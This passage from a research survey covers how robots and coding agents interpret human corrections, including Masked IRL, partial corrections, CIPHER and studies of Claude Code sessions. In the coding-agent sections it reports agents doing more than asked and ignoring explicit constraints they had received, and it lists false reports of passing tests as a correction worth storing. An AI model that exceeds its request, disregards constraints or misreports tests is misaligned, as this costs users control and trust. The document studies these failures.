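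The model would still have to recognise that the bottle is wet. The pasta-box skill doesn't need to recognise anything similar because the arm can feel the shelf, but nothing in ARCHITECT's toolkit measures friction before a grasp. The gripper's width and a camera image can show that the robot has lost an object, but only afterwards. For this bottle, the person may have to say "it's wet", and the stored rule then makes the robot grip more slowly. The stored reason is therefore useful if someone supplies the fact, even though the robot can't check it.

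### How far a stored reason should reach

A rule can also be too broad or too narrow. In an example from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a person says "Don't spill on my laptop" and the robot adds a feature for keeping away from laptops. Later, when only a phone is on the table, the feature has no effect and the person has to correct the robot again. The feature covered the laptop but not the person's broader worry about spilling coffee on electronics. This omission didn't show in the robot's behaviour while the laptop was there.

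*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of situations to which a correction should apply its "reach". In DROC, a stored correction's reach depends mainly on which earlier tasks a language model picks out as similar to a new one, and on a comparison of the objects' appearance that chooses among them. CRAFT keeps many candidate rules along with a memory of particular cases, and gives more weight to whichever has better predicted the person's earlier approvals and rejections. In simulation, CRAFT asked the user fewer questions than language-model agents with memory did, including an adaptation of DROC, but some of those agents made fewer wrong moves and coped better when the requirements changed. The user's feedback was also simulated, and consisted of yes or no without explanation.

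The person's explanation may also be mistaken. Perhaps the baseball escaped because the gripper was off-centre, not because it closed too fast. ARCHITECT would still store the slow grip if the next attempt happened to succeed. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes PhysMem, a system that saves a guess about a physical property only after testing it on the object. ARCHITECT has most of the tools for such a test. It could pick up the ball several times at each speed, with the grip centred and then slightly off, and use its grasp check to see which attempts held.

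## Corrections with words left out: "Stay away" and "No, gently"

Most of the corrections that DROC and ARCHITECT stored were whole sentences. Someone who sees a robot about to make a mistake is more likely to call out "Stay away!" or "No, gently". Both are more definite instructions than "Be careful", one of the phrases in *QuickLAP*, but they leave out information the robot needs next time. "Stay away" omits the object to avoid. Because "No, gently" has no condition, the robot can't tell whether to be gentle always, only with this object, or only on this surface.

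A robot can try to recover the missing part from the person's movement, wait for later corrections to reveal it, or ask.

### Marking what an instruction makes relevant

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm how people want it to carry a coffee mug across a table, past a laptop and a person. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot learns one reward that takes the instruction as input, so the same path can score well under "Stay close to the table" and badly under "Stay away from the table".

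The robot's state consists of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. With few demonstrations, some of these numbers may be confounded. For example, the person might happen to stand behind the laptop in every demonstration of "Stay away from the laptop".

Masked IRL uses GPT-4o to rule out such accidents. The model receives the instruction and a description of the state, and returns a 1 for each number that matters to the instruction and a 0 for each that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", the positions of the gripper and the laptop should get ones, and the other 13 numbers should get zeros. During training, the method adds random noise to the numbers marked 0, one at a time, and penalises the network if the reward changes:

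loss = demonstration loss + λ × (sum of the changes in reward)

The demonstration loss is low when the paths people demonstrated score higher than other paths, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose a state has a reward of 5.0, and shifting the person's position changes it to 5.3. With λ = 10, the value used in simulation, that shift adds 3 to the loss. Shifting the laptop adds nothing, however much the reward changes, because the reward is supposed to depend on the laptop.

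The researchers also tried a simpler version that replaces every irrelevant number with zero before the network receives it. This worked with perfect masks but did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, probably because the network could not use a number that GPT-4o had wrongly marked as irrelevant. The penalty only discourages the network from using such a number, so the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark.

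The simulated preferences combined five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A simulated person could want more of each feature, want less of it or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The rewards were tested on picking the better of two paths for a given preference. A reward that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Masked IRL. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the chosen paths and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL's reward than with the unmasked reward.

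A mask can only narrow the robot's attention within a state the designers have already defined. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, a method that also lets a correction add a feature, remove one, or make one broader or narrower. "Stay away" could require any of these changes, depending on what the robot already tracks.

### "Stay close" and "Table"

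The masks depend on an instruction that names what matters, so the researchers also tested instructions with a part missing. A program generated these by leaving out either the object, as in "Stay close", or the relation, as in "Table", which could mean near the table or away from it.

To fill in the missing words, the researchers gave GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it for a full instruction that explains how the paths differ. Suppose the shortest path passes 12 cm from the laptop and 30 cm from the person, and the demonstrated path passes 28 cm from the laptop and 31 cm from the person. "Stay away" then most likely means "Stay away from the laptop". If the instruction is "Table" and the demonstrated path runs lower than the shortest one, it means "Stay close to the table".

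GPT-5's answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, averaged over five rounds. Random guessing would be right about 42% of the time, since "Stay away" could refer to any of three objects and "Table" has two possible relations. GPT-5 could return two instructions if both fitted, but it averaged only 1.12 per case.

GPT-4o then made masks from the original instructions, the clarified ones and complete ones. The table compares these masks with the correct ones. Precision is the share of the numbers GPT-4o marked relevant that were relevant, recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it marked, and F1 combines the two.

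| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

With an ambiguous instruction, GPT-4o marked 91% of the relevant numbers, but nearly half of what it marked was irrelevant. Clarifying the instruction removed many of the false marks but also a few correct ones, as one would expect if GPT-5 sometimes chose the wrong object. Even with a clear instruction, about a fifth of the marks were wrong, so missing words don't explain all of the error.

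On preferences new to the robot, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better path 21.4% more often than the unmasked reward with ambiguous ones. That comparison changes both the mask and the clarification, though clarification improved every method the researchers tried. The result may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers trained on the clarifications from the most accurate of the five rounds.

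With the same prompt, GPT-5 would probably misinterpret the lifted mug. In one of the prompt's examples, the instruction is "Stay away" and the path goes high above the table and over the laptop. The prompt treats distance from a laptop as horizontal because laptops are flat, so the correct answer is "Stay away from the table". Someone who lifts the mug to protect the laptop's screen would get the same answer. The prompt also restricts GPT-5 to objects visible in the scene, so the clear puddle could never be the answer. If the laptop and a colleague's hand are side by side, GPT-5 can at best return both instructions.

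These experiments used complete demonstrations with generated instructions, and nobody interrupted the robot mid-task. For a real correction, the shortest path may be the wrong comparison. Suppose the robot has already learned to curve around the person, and someone then pushes it away from the laptop as well. Compared with the shortest path, the corrected path avoids both, so "Stay away" appears to refer to both. Comparing it with the path the robot had planned would show that only the laptop prompted the correction. ALGAE already makes that kind of comparison, and most robots could record their own plans.

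### What a correction implies about the last action

When a person only speaks, there is no movement to supply the missing part of "No, gently." *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) studies this case using a theory of how sentences in a conversation connect to what came before. In its example, a robot wipes a table. Marker pen needs quick, firm wiping, while almonds need slow, gentle wiping or they will fly everywhere. The robot starts out knowing neither the substances nor the words for the ways of wiping.

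According to the theory, a sensible correction is true, concerns the latest action and denies something about it, so the robot can infer more than the sentence states. After "No, wipe almonds gently", it can conclude that the substance was almonds, even if it didn't recognise them, because a remark about almonds would otherwise be irrelevant. It can also conclude that almonds call for gentle wiping and that its own wiping wasn't gentle. After "No, gently", it can still conclude that its wiping wasn't gentle and that something about the situation calls for gentleness, but not what that something is. Appelgren and Lascarides call this a partial correction.

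Corrections also teach words differently from instructions. After an instruction such as "Pick up the red block", the robot can assume that there is a red block in front of it. In a correction, "gently" describes what the robot failed to do, so the robot gets an example of what the word excludes. It gets examples of gentle wiping later, when it tries again and the teacher says "yes".

In a shorter version of the paper, Appelgren and Lascarides list three possible sources of the robot's error. It may have failed to recognise the almonds, not known the rule about them, or tried to be gentle and pressed too hard. After a full correction, the robot still has to work out which of these happened, and after a partial one it also has to work out what the correction refers to.

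### Three rules that fit one correction

The experiments used an abstract version of wiping. The agent saw a coloured shape instead of a table with something on it, and responded by picking a speed, an energy and a direction. Hidden rules linked colours and shapes to ways of acting. For example, red things might need quick actions.

Suppose the agent acts slowly on a red square and the teacher says "No, do it quickly". Three rules fit the correction: red things need quick actions, squares need quick actions, or only red squares do. The agent keeps two counts for each rule, α for evidence in favour and β for evidence against, and its belief in the rule is α / (α + β). If both counts start at 1, its belief in each rule starts at 1/2. The correction adds 1 to α for all three rules, so its belief in each rises to 2/3.

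The agent then acts slowly on a red circle, and the teacher says "yes". This is evidence against the rule about red things, so its β rises to 2 and the agent's belief in it falls to 2/4. The other two rules don't apply to circles, so the agent's belief in them doesn't change. A "yes" to a slow action on a blue square would lower the agent's belief in the rule about squares in the same way.

| Feedback | Red → quickly | Square → quickly | Red square → quickly |
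|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "No, do it quickly" (red square, slow) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| "Yes" (red circle, slow) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| "Yes" (blue square, slow) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If the teacher is always right and the agent is sure about what it saw and did, a single "yes" to a slow action on a red circle should rule out the first rule. The counts lower the rule's probability only to 1/2, which is cautious but sensible for an agent that is still learning what "red" and "slow" mean.

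The agent's belief in the three rules rises equally only if it is certain that the square is red. Otherwise, for the two rules that mention red, it adds its estimate of that probability to α instead of 1. If it is 80% sure, α goes from 1 to 1.8 for these rules, and its belief in each rises to 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. Its belief in the rule about squares still rises to 0.67, because it recognises shapes perfectly. After a partial correction, the agent therefore slightly favours the rule about squares, although the teacher's words gave it no reason to.

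The agent learns which rule is too broad only by acting slowly on something the rule covers. After the correction, it has good reason to act quickly on red circles too. If no rule forbids that, the teacher says "yes", and the agent never finds out that the speed was unnecessary. A robot that lifted the mug over everything on the table might go uncorrected for the same reason. In Lampinen and colleagues' magic-wand experiment, by contrast, the agents learned to change one property at a time, which would soon tell the rules apart.

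### How much the missing condition cost

The researchers ran five sets of rules, with 100 coloured shapes in each set, and counted how often the simulated teacher had to correct the agent. In one experiment, every correction stated the condition, as in "No, when you see red squares do it gently". In the other, about half of them left it out.

| Agent | Mistakes, all conditions stated | Mistakes, about half left out |
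|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |
| Learns only from "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Full method, ignores "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Full method, ignores examples of what a word excludes | 10 | 22 |
| Full method | 5 | 11 |

The full method made significantly fewer mistakes than the agent that learned only from "yes" and "no", and it made almost none by the last shapes. "Yes" and the examples of what a word excludes both mattered. Without those examples, the agent did no better than the one that learned only from "yes" and "no", and it did worse when the corrections were partial.

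The task in the second experiment must have been harder, because even the random agent, which ignores everything the teacher says, made about twice as many mistakes there. The doubling in the last row is therefore not good evidence that leaving out the condition doubled the mistakes. The agent that learned only from "yes" and "no" is a fairer comparison. The full method made half as many mistakes as that agent when all conditions were stated, and about a third fewer when half were missing. With only five sets of rules, the size of this difference is uncertain, but it suggests that partial corrections keep much of the value of full ones.

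That depends on the full corrections the agent also received. A partial correction can't teach the agent a colour it has never heard of, so the researchers made sure that every colour in a partially stated rule also appeared in some full correction. The two versions of the paper differ on how full and partial corrections were mixed. In the longer one, half of the rules were always stated partially. In the shorter one, the teacher chose at random whether to state each correction fully or partially, so an agent that was unsure about a rule would probably soon hear it in full.

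No people took part in either experiment. The teacher was a program that never made a mistake, and the researchers had built the theory of sensible corrections into the agent. In *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (2021), Appelgren and Lascarides reported that a similar agent could still learn its task when some of the teacher's corrections were wrong.

### "Red blocks should be on blue blocks"

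The 2023 paper extends *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (2020), in which the same researchers had an agent build towers from ten coloured blocks. When the agent broke a hidden rule, the teacher said, for example, "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks". The correction names both colours, but it could mean either that every red block needs a blue block under it or that every blue block needs a red block on top.

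The agent can often tell from its last action which rule it broke. Putting a red block on a green one breaks the first rule, and putting a green block on a blue one breaks the second. An agent that knows the colours can therefore identify the rule, and one that knows the rule can learn the colours. If it knows neither, it asks a yes/no question, such as "Is the block I just placed red?" From either answer, it can work out both the rule and the colours.

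People can also mark the difference by stress. "Red blocks should be on BLUE blocks" gives the first rule, and "RED blocks should be on blue blocks" gives the second. Speech recognition does not reliably detect stress, according to the 2020 paper, so a spoken correction can lose its condition when it is transcribed. Typed corrections rarely mark stress.

The researchers gave the agent 50 building problems for each set of rules and averaged over 50 sets. The number of corrections depended on how many rules there were to learn and of what kind:

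| Agent | Corrections over 50 problems |
|---|---|
| Learns nothing from one problem to the next | 200–288 |
| Learns from "no" and the teacher's pointing | 75–126 |
| Learns from the words too | 15–38 |

The teacher could also say "No, that is wrong for the same reason". This correction doesn't mention an object, condition or direction, but the agent could look for the reason in an earlier correction. This helped most when both versions of the red-and-blue rule applied. The average number of corrections fell from 17.7 to 11.8, because the agent knew that two mistakes had broken the same rule. With other rules, the gain was inconsistent.

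### Infer, wait or ask

Inferring the missing part from movement takes no extra effort from the person and works straight away. But it requires a movement that distinguishes between the candidates, and lifting the mug doesn't distinguish between the laptop and the hand.

Waiting requires no movement, but the person has to keep correcting the robot, and a mistake with a full mug is worse than one with a coloured square. Waiting also works only if later situations distinguish the candidate reasons. The puddle causes a different problem, because the person corrects the robot for staying low beside the laptop only on wet days. The robot's counts for and against the laptop rule would both grow, and its belief in the rule might settle near 1/2. If it stays there after many corrections, that is a sign that the real reason is something the robot can't observe.

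The robot could then ask. Appelgren and Lascarides deliberately left this option out of their 2023 experiments, although they mention that a question could resolve a partial correction. In *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (2025), Rubavičius treats asking as a trade-off. A question takes up the teacher's time, while acting on a wrong belief spoils the task, so the agent has to learn when a question is worthwhile. As an invented example, a question might carry a penalty of 1 and a spoiled attempt a penalty of 10. If the robot thinks the laptop and the hand are equally likely to be the reason, and acting on the wrong one spoils the task, guessing has an average penalty of 5, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the average penalty is 0.5, so it should go ahead.

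### A robot that names what it is unsure about

Merker and colleagues ran the most direct test of asking with real people. Their robot names the feature it is unsure how to handle and requests new demonstrations of carrying a mug. As in Masked IRL, the person gives demonstrations rather than interrupting the robot.

The robot finds the neglected feature by comparing how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If someone keeps the mug within two degrees of upright every time but passes the laptop at 5, 30, 12 and 41 cm, they were probably paying attention to the angle and not to the laptop. To judge how much variation is a lot, the researchers simulated robots that did or didn't try to control each feature. They also used GPT-5.2 to drop features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork, so that the robot wouldn't ask about them.

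In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations and asked for up to five more. Asking about the feature it had identified worked better than asking about random features, and nearly as well as knowing the neglected feature in advance. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because demonstrations that handled the other three features can happen to do well on height too.

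Twelve people then taught a real arm. The researchers told them at the start to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person taught the robot under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the second, it showed the path it would take before asking. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on that. The feature was distance to the person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. The robot always asked about the right feature, so the study tested the value of the question and not the robot's ability to choose the feature.

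| Condition | Change in reward after the new demonstrations |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its path | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The difference between the last row and the other two was significant (p < 0.001), but all the changes were small on a scale from 0 to 1. Watching the robot's path didn't help, and people who watched it often misjudged which feature the robot was missing. So even someone who sees a robot's mistake may misjudge its cause.

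Most of the gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, for example, it treated the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else. When the researchers switched off this weighting, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, no better than in the other two conditions. People who focused on the named feature were less consistent about the others, and without the weighting, the robot interpreted that inconsistency as indifference to those other features. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The question was therefore useful mainly because it identified the feature that the demonstrations were about. A reason the person gave without being asked would provide the same information.

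The question named the object but left out the relation, like "Table" in Masked IRL. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than they had without guidance. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. The average distance hardly changed, but the distances were much more spread out. In the task about distance to the person, the standard deviation was 0.099, compared with 0.022 when the robot gave no guidance. Participants differed this way even though the researchers had told them beforehand to keep the mug away from people and electronics.

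Naming the feature didn't make teaching feel easier, as participants reported about the same workload in all three conditions. Five preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to see its path, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two said that knowing exactly what confused the robot made them think harder about how to show it.

A choice between two paths could supply the missing relation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of diagnosis, but the robot asks which of two behaviours the person prefers and tells them which features to pay attention to. If one path passes closer to the laptop than the other, the person's answer gives the direction without anyone having to state it. One choice doesn't give an exact distance, but the robot can narrow that down with more pairs.

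The person can also supply the distinguishing feature if the robot asks for it. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2023), in *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations*, simulated a learner that confused similar objects, such as brandy and burgundy glasses. After its first mistake with a pair, it asked how the two differed. The answer "Brandy glasses have short stems" names the feature and, as a reply to that question, implies that burgundy glasses don't. Learners that used both the statement and the implication learned from fewer examples than those that didn't.

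The same question could work for the mug, if the robot asked how the lifted path differed from one the person had not corrected. "Was that for the laptop or the hand?" would be quicker to answer, but it allows for only those two reasons. An open question would let the person mention the water.

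## Typed corrections to software agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the programmer's computer. The programmer sees its steps as text and can correct it in their own words, so any typed correction can include a reason. But programmers can leave the reason out, or undo the agent's work without typing anything.

### Stopping the agent

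Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to interrupt Claude Code, its coding agent. Pressing Esc cancels the running command, and the agent waits for an instruction. If the programmer types a message and presses Enter, the agent keeps running and the model receives the message after the current commands finish, before its next step. A programmer can also refuse a command that the agent asks permission to run. Anthropic recommends that developers who build their own software on the agent send the model a message explaining the refusal, after which it "may adjust its approach". In GitHub's agent, Copilot CLI, a programmer can similarly cancel an operation or roll the files back to an earlier point in the session.

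Claude Code saves every message, command and result in a text file, so a typed correction is in the same record as the action it concerns. Most of the robot logs had no place for such corrections. The model can use the correction in the same session without retraining, because the message becomes part of the text it reads before choosing each later step.

The agent can still misunderstand or lose a correction. If it is reading three files at once and the programmer types "not that one", the message arrives after the agent has read all three, and "that one" could mean any of them. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a key that sends a message without waiting for the reads to finish. In a long session, Claude Code also summarizes the conversation, and the summary may omit detailed instructions from early on.

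Programmers are probably refusing proposed actions less often, because Claude Code now normally starts in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the programmer. If so, more corrections will come after the agent has acted.

### A silent revert

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to store customers' phone numbers. The agent changes the program and also edits a migration file, a script that changes the structure of the database. The programmer opens the migration file, restores the old version and types nothing. At least three reasons fit:

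| Reason for the revert | What the agent should do next time |
|---|---|
| Wrong file | Leave the old script alone and write a new one |
| Wrong style | Edit the same file, following the project's conventions |
| Wrong time | Make the same edit after the next release |

Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file that the model has read changes on disk. If a programmer undoes the model's edit, the model can compare the restored file with that edit and see exactly what the programmer removed, but not why. A formatting program could presumably trigger the same kind of note. An agent that finds the phone-number column missing might well add it again.

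Now suppose the programmer adds, "Production applies these by hand." In this company, a person runs each script on the live database, which programmers call production. The agent may find no mention of this in the project's files. It may even find evidence of the opposite, such as a program that runs the scripts automatically on the programmers' own computers. For the agent, the manual step is an unobserved feature, like the clear water beside the laptop.

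The sentence contains no command and leaves the reason partly unclear. It makes a complaint about style unlikely. The programmer may mean that someone has already run the old script, so editing it will never change the live database, or that the new program could crash if it goes live before anyone has run the script. A language model can probably infer both possibilities from general knowledge of databases. It could then cover both by writing a new script and telling the programmer to have someone run it before the release.

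A fourth possible reason is that the agent did too much. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was asked for a minimal change, to allow empty values in one database column, and expanded it into a full migration workflow.

### Learning from edits alone

A method from 2024 tried to recover people's preferences from edits without any explanation. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied a writing assistant whose user corrects its drafts directly. Their algorithm, CIPHER, keeps the language model frozen and stores short descriptions of what the user seems to like. For each new document, it works as follows:

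1. It finds the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the descriptions stored with them.
2. GPT-4 merges these into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is very small, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise GPT-4 writes a new description that best explains the edit, and CIPHER stores that.

The experiments covered summaries and emails written from notes, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 also played the user, whose hidden preferences depended on where the document came from. For Wikipedia pages, for example, the user wanted brief bullet points with parallel structure. The table shows how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the user changed in total with the best version of CIPHER for each task. The last column shows how often CIPHER's description was closer to the user's true preference for that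 kind of document than to the preferences for other kinds.

| Task | No learning | CIPHER | Agent told the true preference | Description closest to the right preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 48,269 | 32,974 | 6,573 | 48% (chance 20%) |
| Emails | 31,103 | 8,391 | 1,851 | 36% (chance 25%) |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails, though its description of the user's preference matched the right one less than half the time. An agent can thus save the user much work without identifying what the user wanted. For summaries of research papers, the user wanted the style of a tweet, with simple English and emojis. After more than 190 documents, CIPHER's description included the emojis but also bullet points, which the user had not asked for.

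In the small part of the evaluation that involved people, three participants edited 20 drafts to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the drafts from an agent that knew the preference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that edits are open to "diverse interpretations". Their hidden preferences were all about style, so the experiment included nothing like an edit that came at the wrong time.

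Later work shows two further ways that edits can mislead. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), the agent wrongly inferred that the user liked a question-and-answer format and wrote a summary in it. The simulated user, who wanted a text for young children, simplified the language but left the questions in place, so the edited text looked like evidence that the user liked the format. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), which trains a model on logs of edits, includes simulated "weak" users, who edit for only some of their preferences each time and so may leave in features they dislike.

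*DoubleAgents* (2025), a system for work such as arranging speakers and sending invitations, also records when the user made an edit. One example in its language model's prompt describes how the user changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" when first writing to someone about available dates. Another describes the user removing two people from a plan and keeping two others "who are both faculty members", though the user never mentioned faculty. This example shows the model how to add a likely reason, but the user might have removed the two people because they were on holiday.

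### How often programmers correct agents

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to share them. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished, about half of all turns in total. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

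These figures are approximate. A language model labelled the pushback, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79% of test cases. The sample consists of early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions whose output the user abandoned are mostly missing. Pushback also includes messages from users who changed their minds.

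Baumann and colleagues separate corrections, which supply missing information or a new direction, from bare rejections such as "undo that" and from reports that something doesn't work. Their correction label would cover both messages that give a reason, such as "Production applies these by hand", and messages that don't, such as "I said X not Y". One user asked for a change to a README, a file that describes a project, and the agent started installing software. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, which added nothing to the log except that the first attempt was wrong.

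Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions, partly from an earlier release of the same dataset, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The most common problem, in 38.3% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit constraint. A language model also judged the cause of each problem and could not determine it in 26.9% of episodes, including almost half of those involving faulty code. The cause of the agent's failure may differ from the developer's reason for objecting. For example, a developer who writes "It still crashes" fully states the reason for objecting but not the cause of the crash.

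The study excludes silent reverts because they don't appear in the conversation. Among the few episodes with a visible resolution, developers were most likely to take over the work when the agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues think this is because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to remove. Action-only logs may therefore be most common when the problem is how much the agent did.

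A survey of 203 developers asked for reasons directly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, let them choose from a list of reasons for intervening:

- The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%).
- It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
- It changed more than they had requested (51%).
- It was about to modify files it should not touch (35%).
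- It was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

These are the reasons developers remembered, not what they typed at the time. One wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions." It is also risky to read silence as approval, because 64% of the 203 developers surveyed often approved at least one kind of action without close review. They may not have looked at an action they didn't stop.

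None of these studies counts how often a correction includes a reason. The closest count, from the study of spoken reactions to robots' errors, covered any extra information, not only reasons. Typing takes more effort than speaking, but programmers may expect a coding agent to make better use of an explanation than a robot would.

### Do stored corrections help later?

The session studies don't test this directly either. Tang and colleagues found that 51.9% of sessions had a problem when the previous session in the same project had one, compared with 33.6% when it did not. Corrections evidently did not stop problems from recurring, but some projects are harder and some developers complain more, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers also did not check whether anyone had stored the earlier correction.

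Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, came closer. They took 89 recorded sessions in which a user had objected to something, and had a new agent redo the work with a simulated user. They ran one agent with instructions to avoid the actions the real user had objected to, and another with instructions to repeat them. Each attempt's score was the share of the user's goals it met, multiplied by

(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

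where the counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent five further messages and the simulated user needed only two, the score doubles. The agent that avoided the actions won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied 14, a win rate of 66.3%.

The result shows that knowing about the objections helped, but it probably overstates the benefit of storing them. The comparison agent had instructions to make the mistakes, so it performed worse than an ordinary agent with no memory. Both agents also redid the same work, whereas a stored correction has to help with a different task. With three other simulated users, the advantage was not statistically significant.

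In *SWE-WhatIf*, a language model extracts from the recording what the user wanted, the criteria for accepting it and the conditions under which each request arose. The simulated user then objects to an early commit (a saved set of changes) only if the new agent commits early. An alternative simulated user kept the original messages, with a note on when to send each one. When the new agent did something different, no message fitted, and this simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. Kim and colleagues found at least one such passive reply in 96.1% of its replays, compared with 5.6% for their own method. Storing the criterion behind a user's words may therefore be more useful than storing the words themselves.

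### This step, this project or always

A correction rarely states how long it should last or how widely it applies. A programmer who types "Don't touch the migrations" may mean during this step, until tomorrow's release, in this project or in every project. The agent can obey immediately without knowing which. Duration and scope matter only when the correction has to be stored, and the storage location then often determines both.

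According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session starts without the earlier conversations. Claude Code carries knowledge over in two ways. Programmers can write instruction files, usually named CLAUDE.md, and the company suggests adding an entry after typing the same correction in two sessions. The model also writes its own notes, partly from corrections, and decides what is worth keeping. With training data included, the possible places cover a wide range:

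| Where the correction is kept | Where it applies | A correction that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | This session, unless the summary drops it | "Not yet, the release is tomorrow" |
| A rule for certain files | Work on files that match a pattern | "Never edit a script that someone has already run" |
| The project's instruction file, or the model's own notes | Later sessions in this project | "Production applies these by hand" |
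| The programmer's personal file | All of one person's projects | "Keep your explanations short" |
| The organisation's file | Everyone in the organisation | "Ask before changing customer data" |
| Training data | Everyone who uses the trained model | "Don't report tests as passing if you haven't run them" |

The model's own notes apply to one project. If it notes "Don't touch the migrations" there, a remark meant only for tomorrow's release becomes a lasting rule. A general preference for short explanations, kept in the same notes, would not apply to the programmer's other projects. DROC's stored notes had a similar problem with temporary facts, such as a shelf being full.

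A stated reason helps the agent judge a correction's scope because it shows when the correction stops applying. A correction made because "the release is tomorrow" expires in a day. One made because "production applies these by hand" lasts until the company changes its procedure, though it may apply to only one of a project's two databases. The agent may not find out when the procedure changes, so somebody has to remove the note recording the correction.

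A rule that is too broad can be worse than no rule. Gao and colleagues tested a version of their writing assistant that inferred one preference from all past edits and applied it to every document. On summaries, the user had to change 20% more text than with no learning. On emails, it reduced editing by 14%, perhaps because preferences for different kinds of email were more alike.

Even a rule with the right scope may have no effect. Claude Code gives the model stored instructions as context but does not enforce them. The model is less likely to follow instructions in long files, and it may choose arbitrarily between rules that conflict. In about three quarters of the broken constraints that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had clearly received the instruction but did not follow it. Programmers who need certainty can set up a program that blocks an action, such as any edit to the migration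 files. This fixes the scope exactly, but it would also stop the new script that the programmer wanted.

Training has the widest reach. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* trains on the kind of logs a deployed writing or coding assistant would collect. If a company trained a shared model on the phone-number session, the model might learn to avoid migration files in projects where scripts run automatically. Gao and colleagues chose not to retrain the model, partly because a separate model for each user would be expensive and partly because the model's safety test results might no longer hold afterward.

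The agent could also ask, "Just for now, or always in this project?" The programmer could answer in a second, or reply with the reason instead. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.
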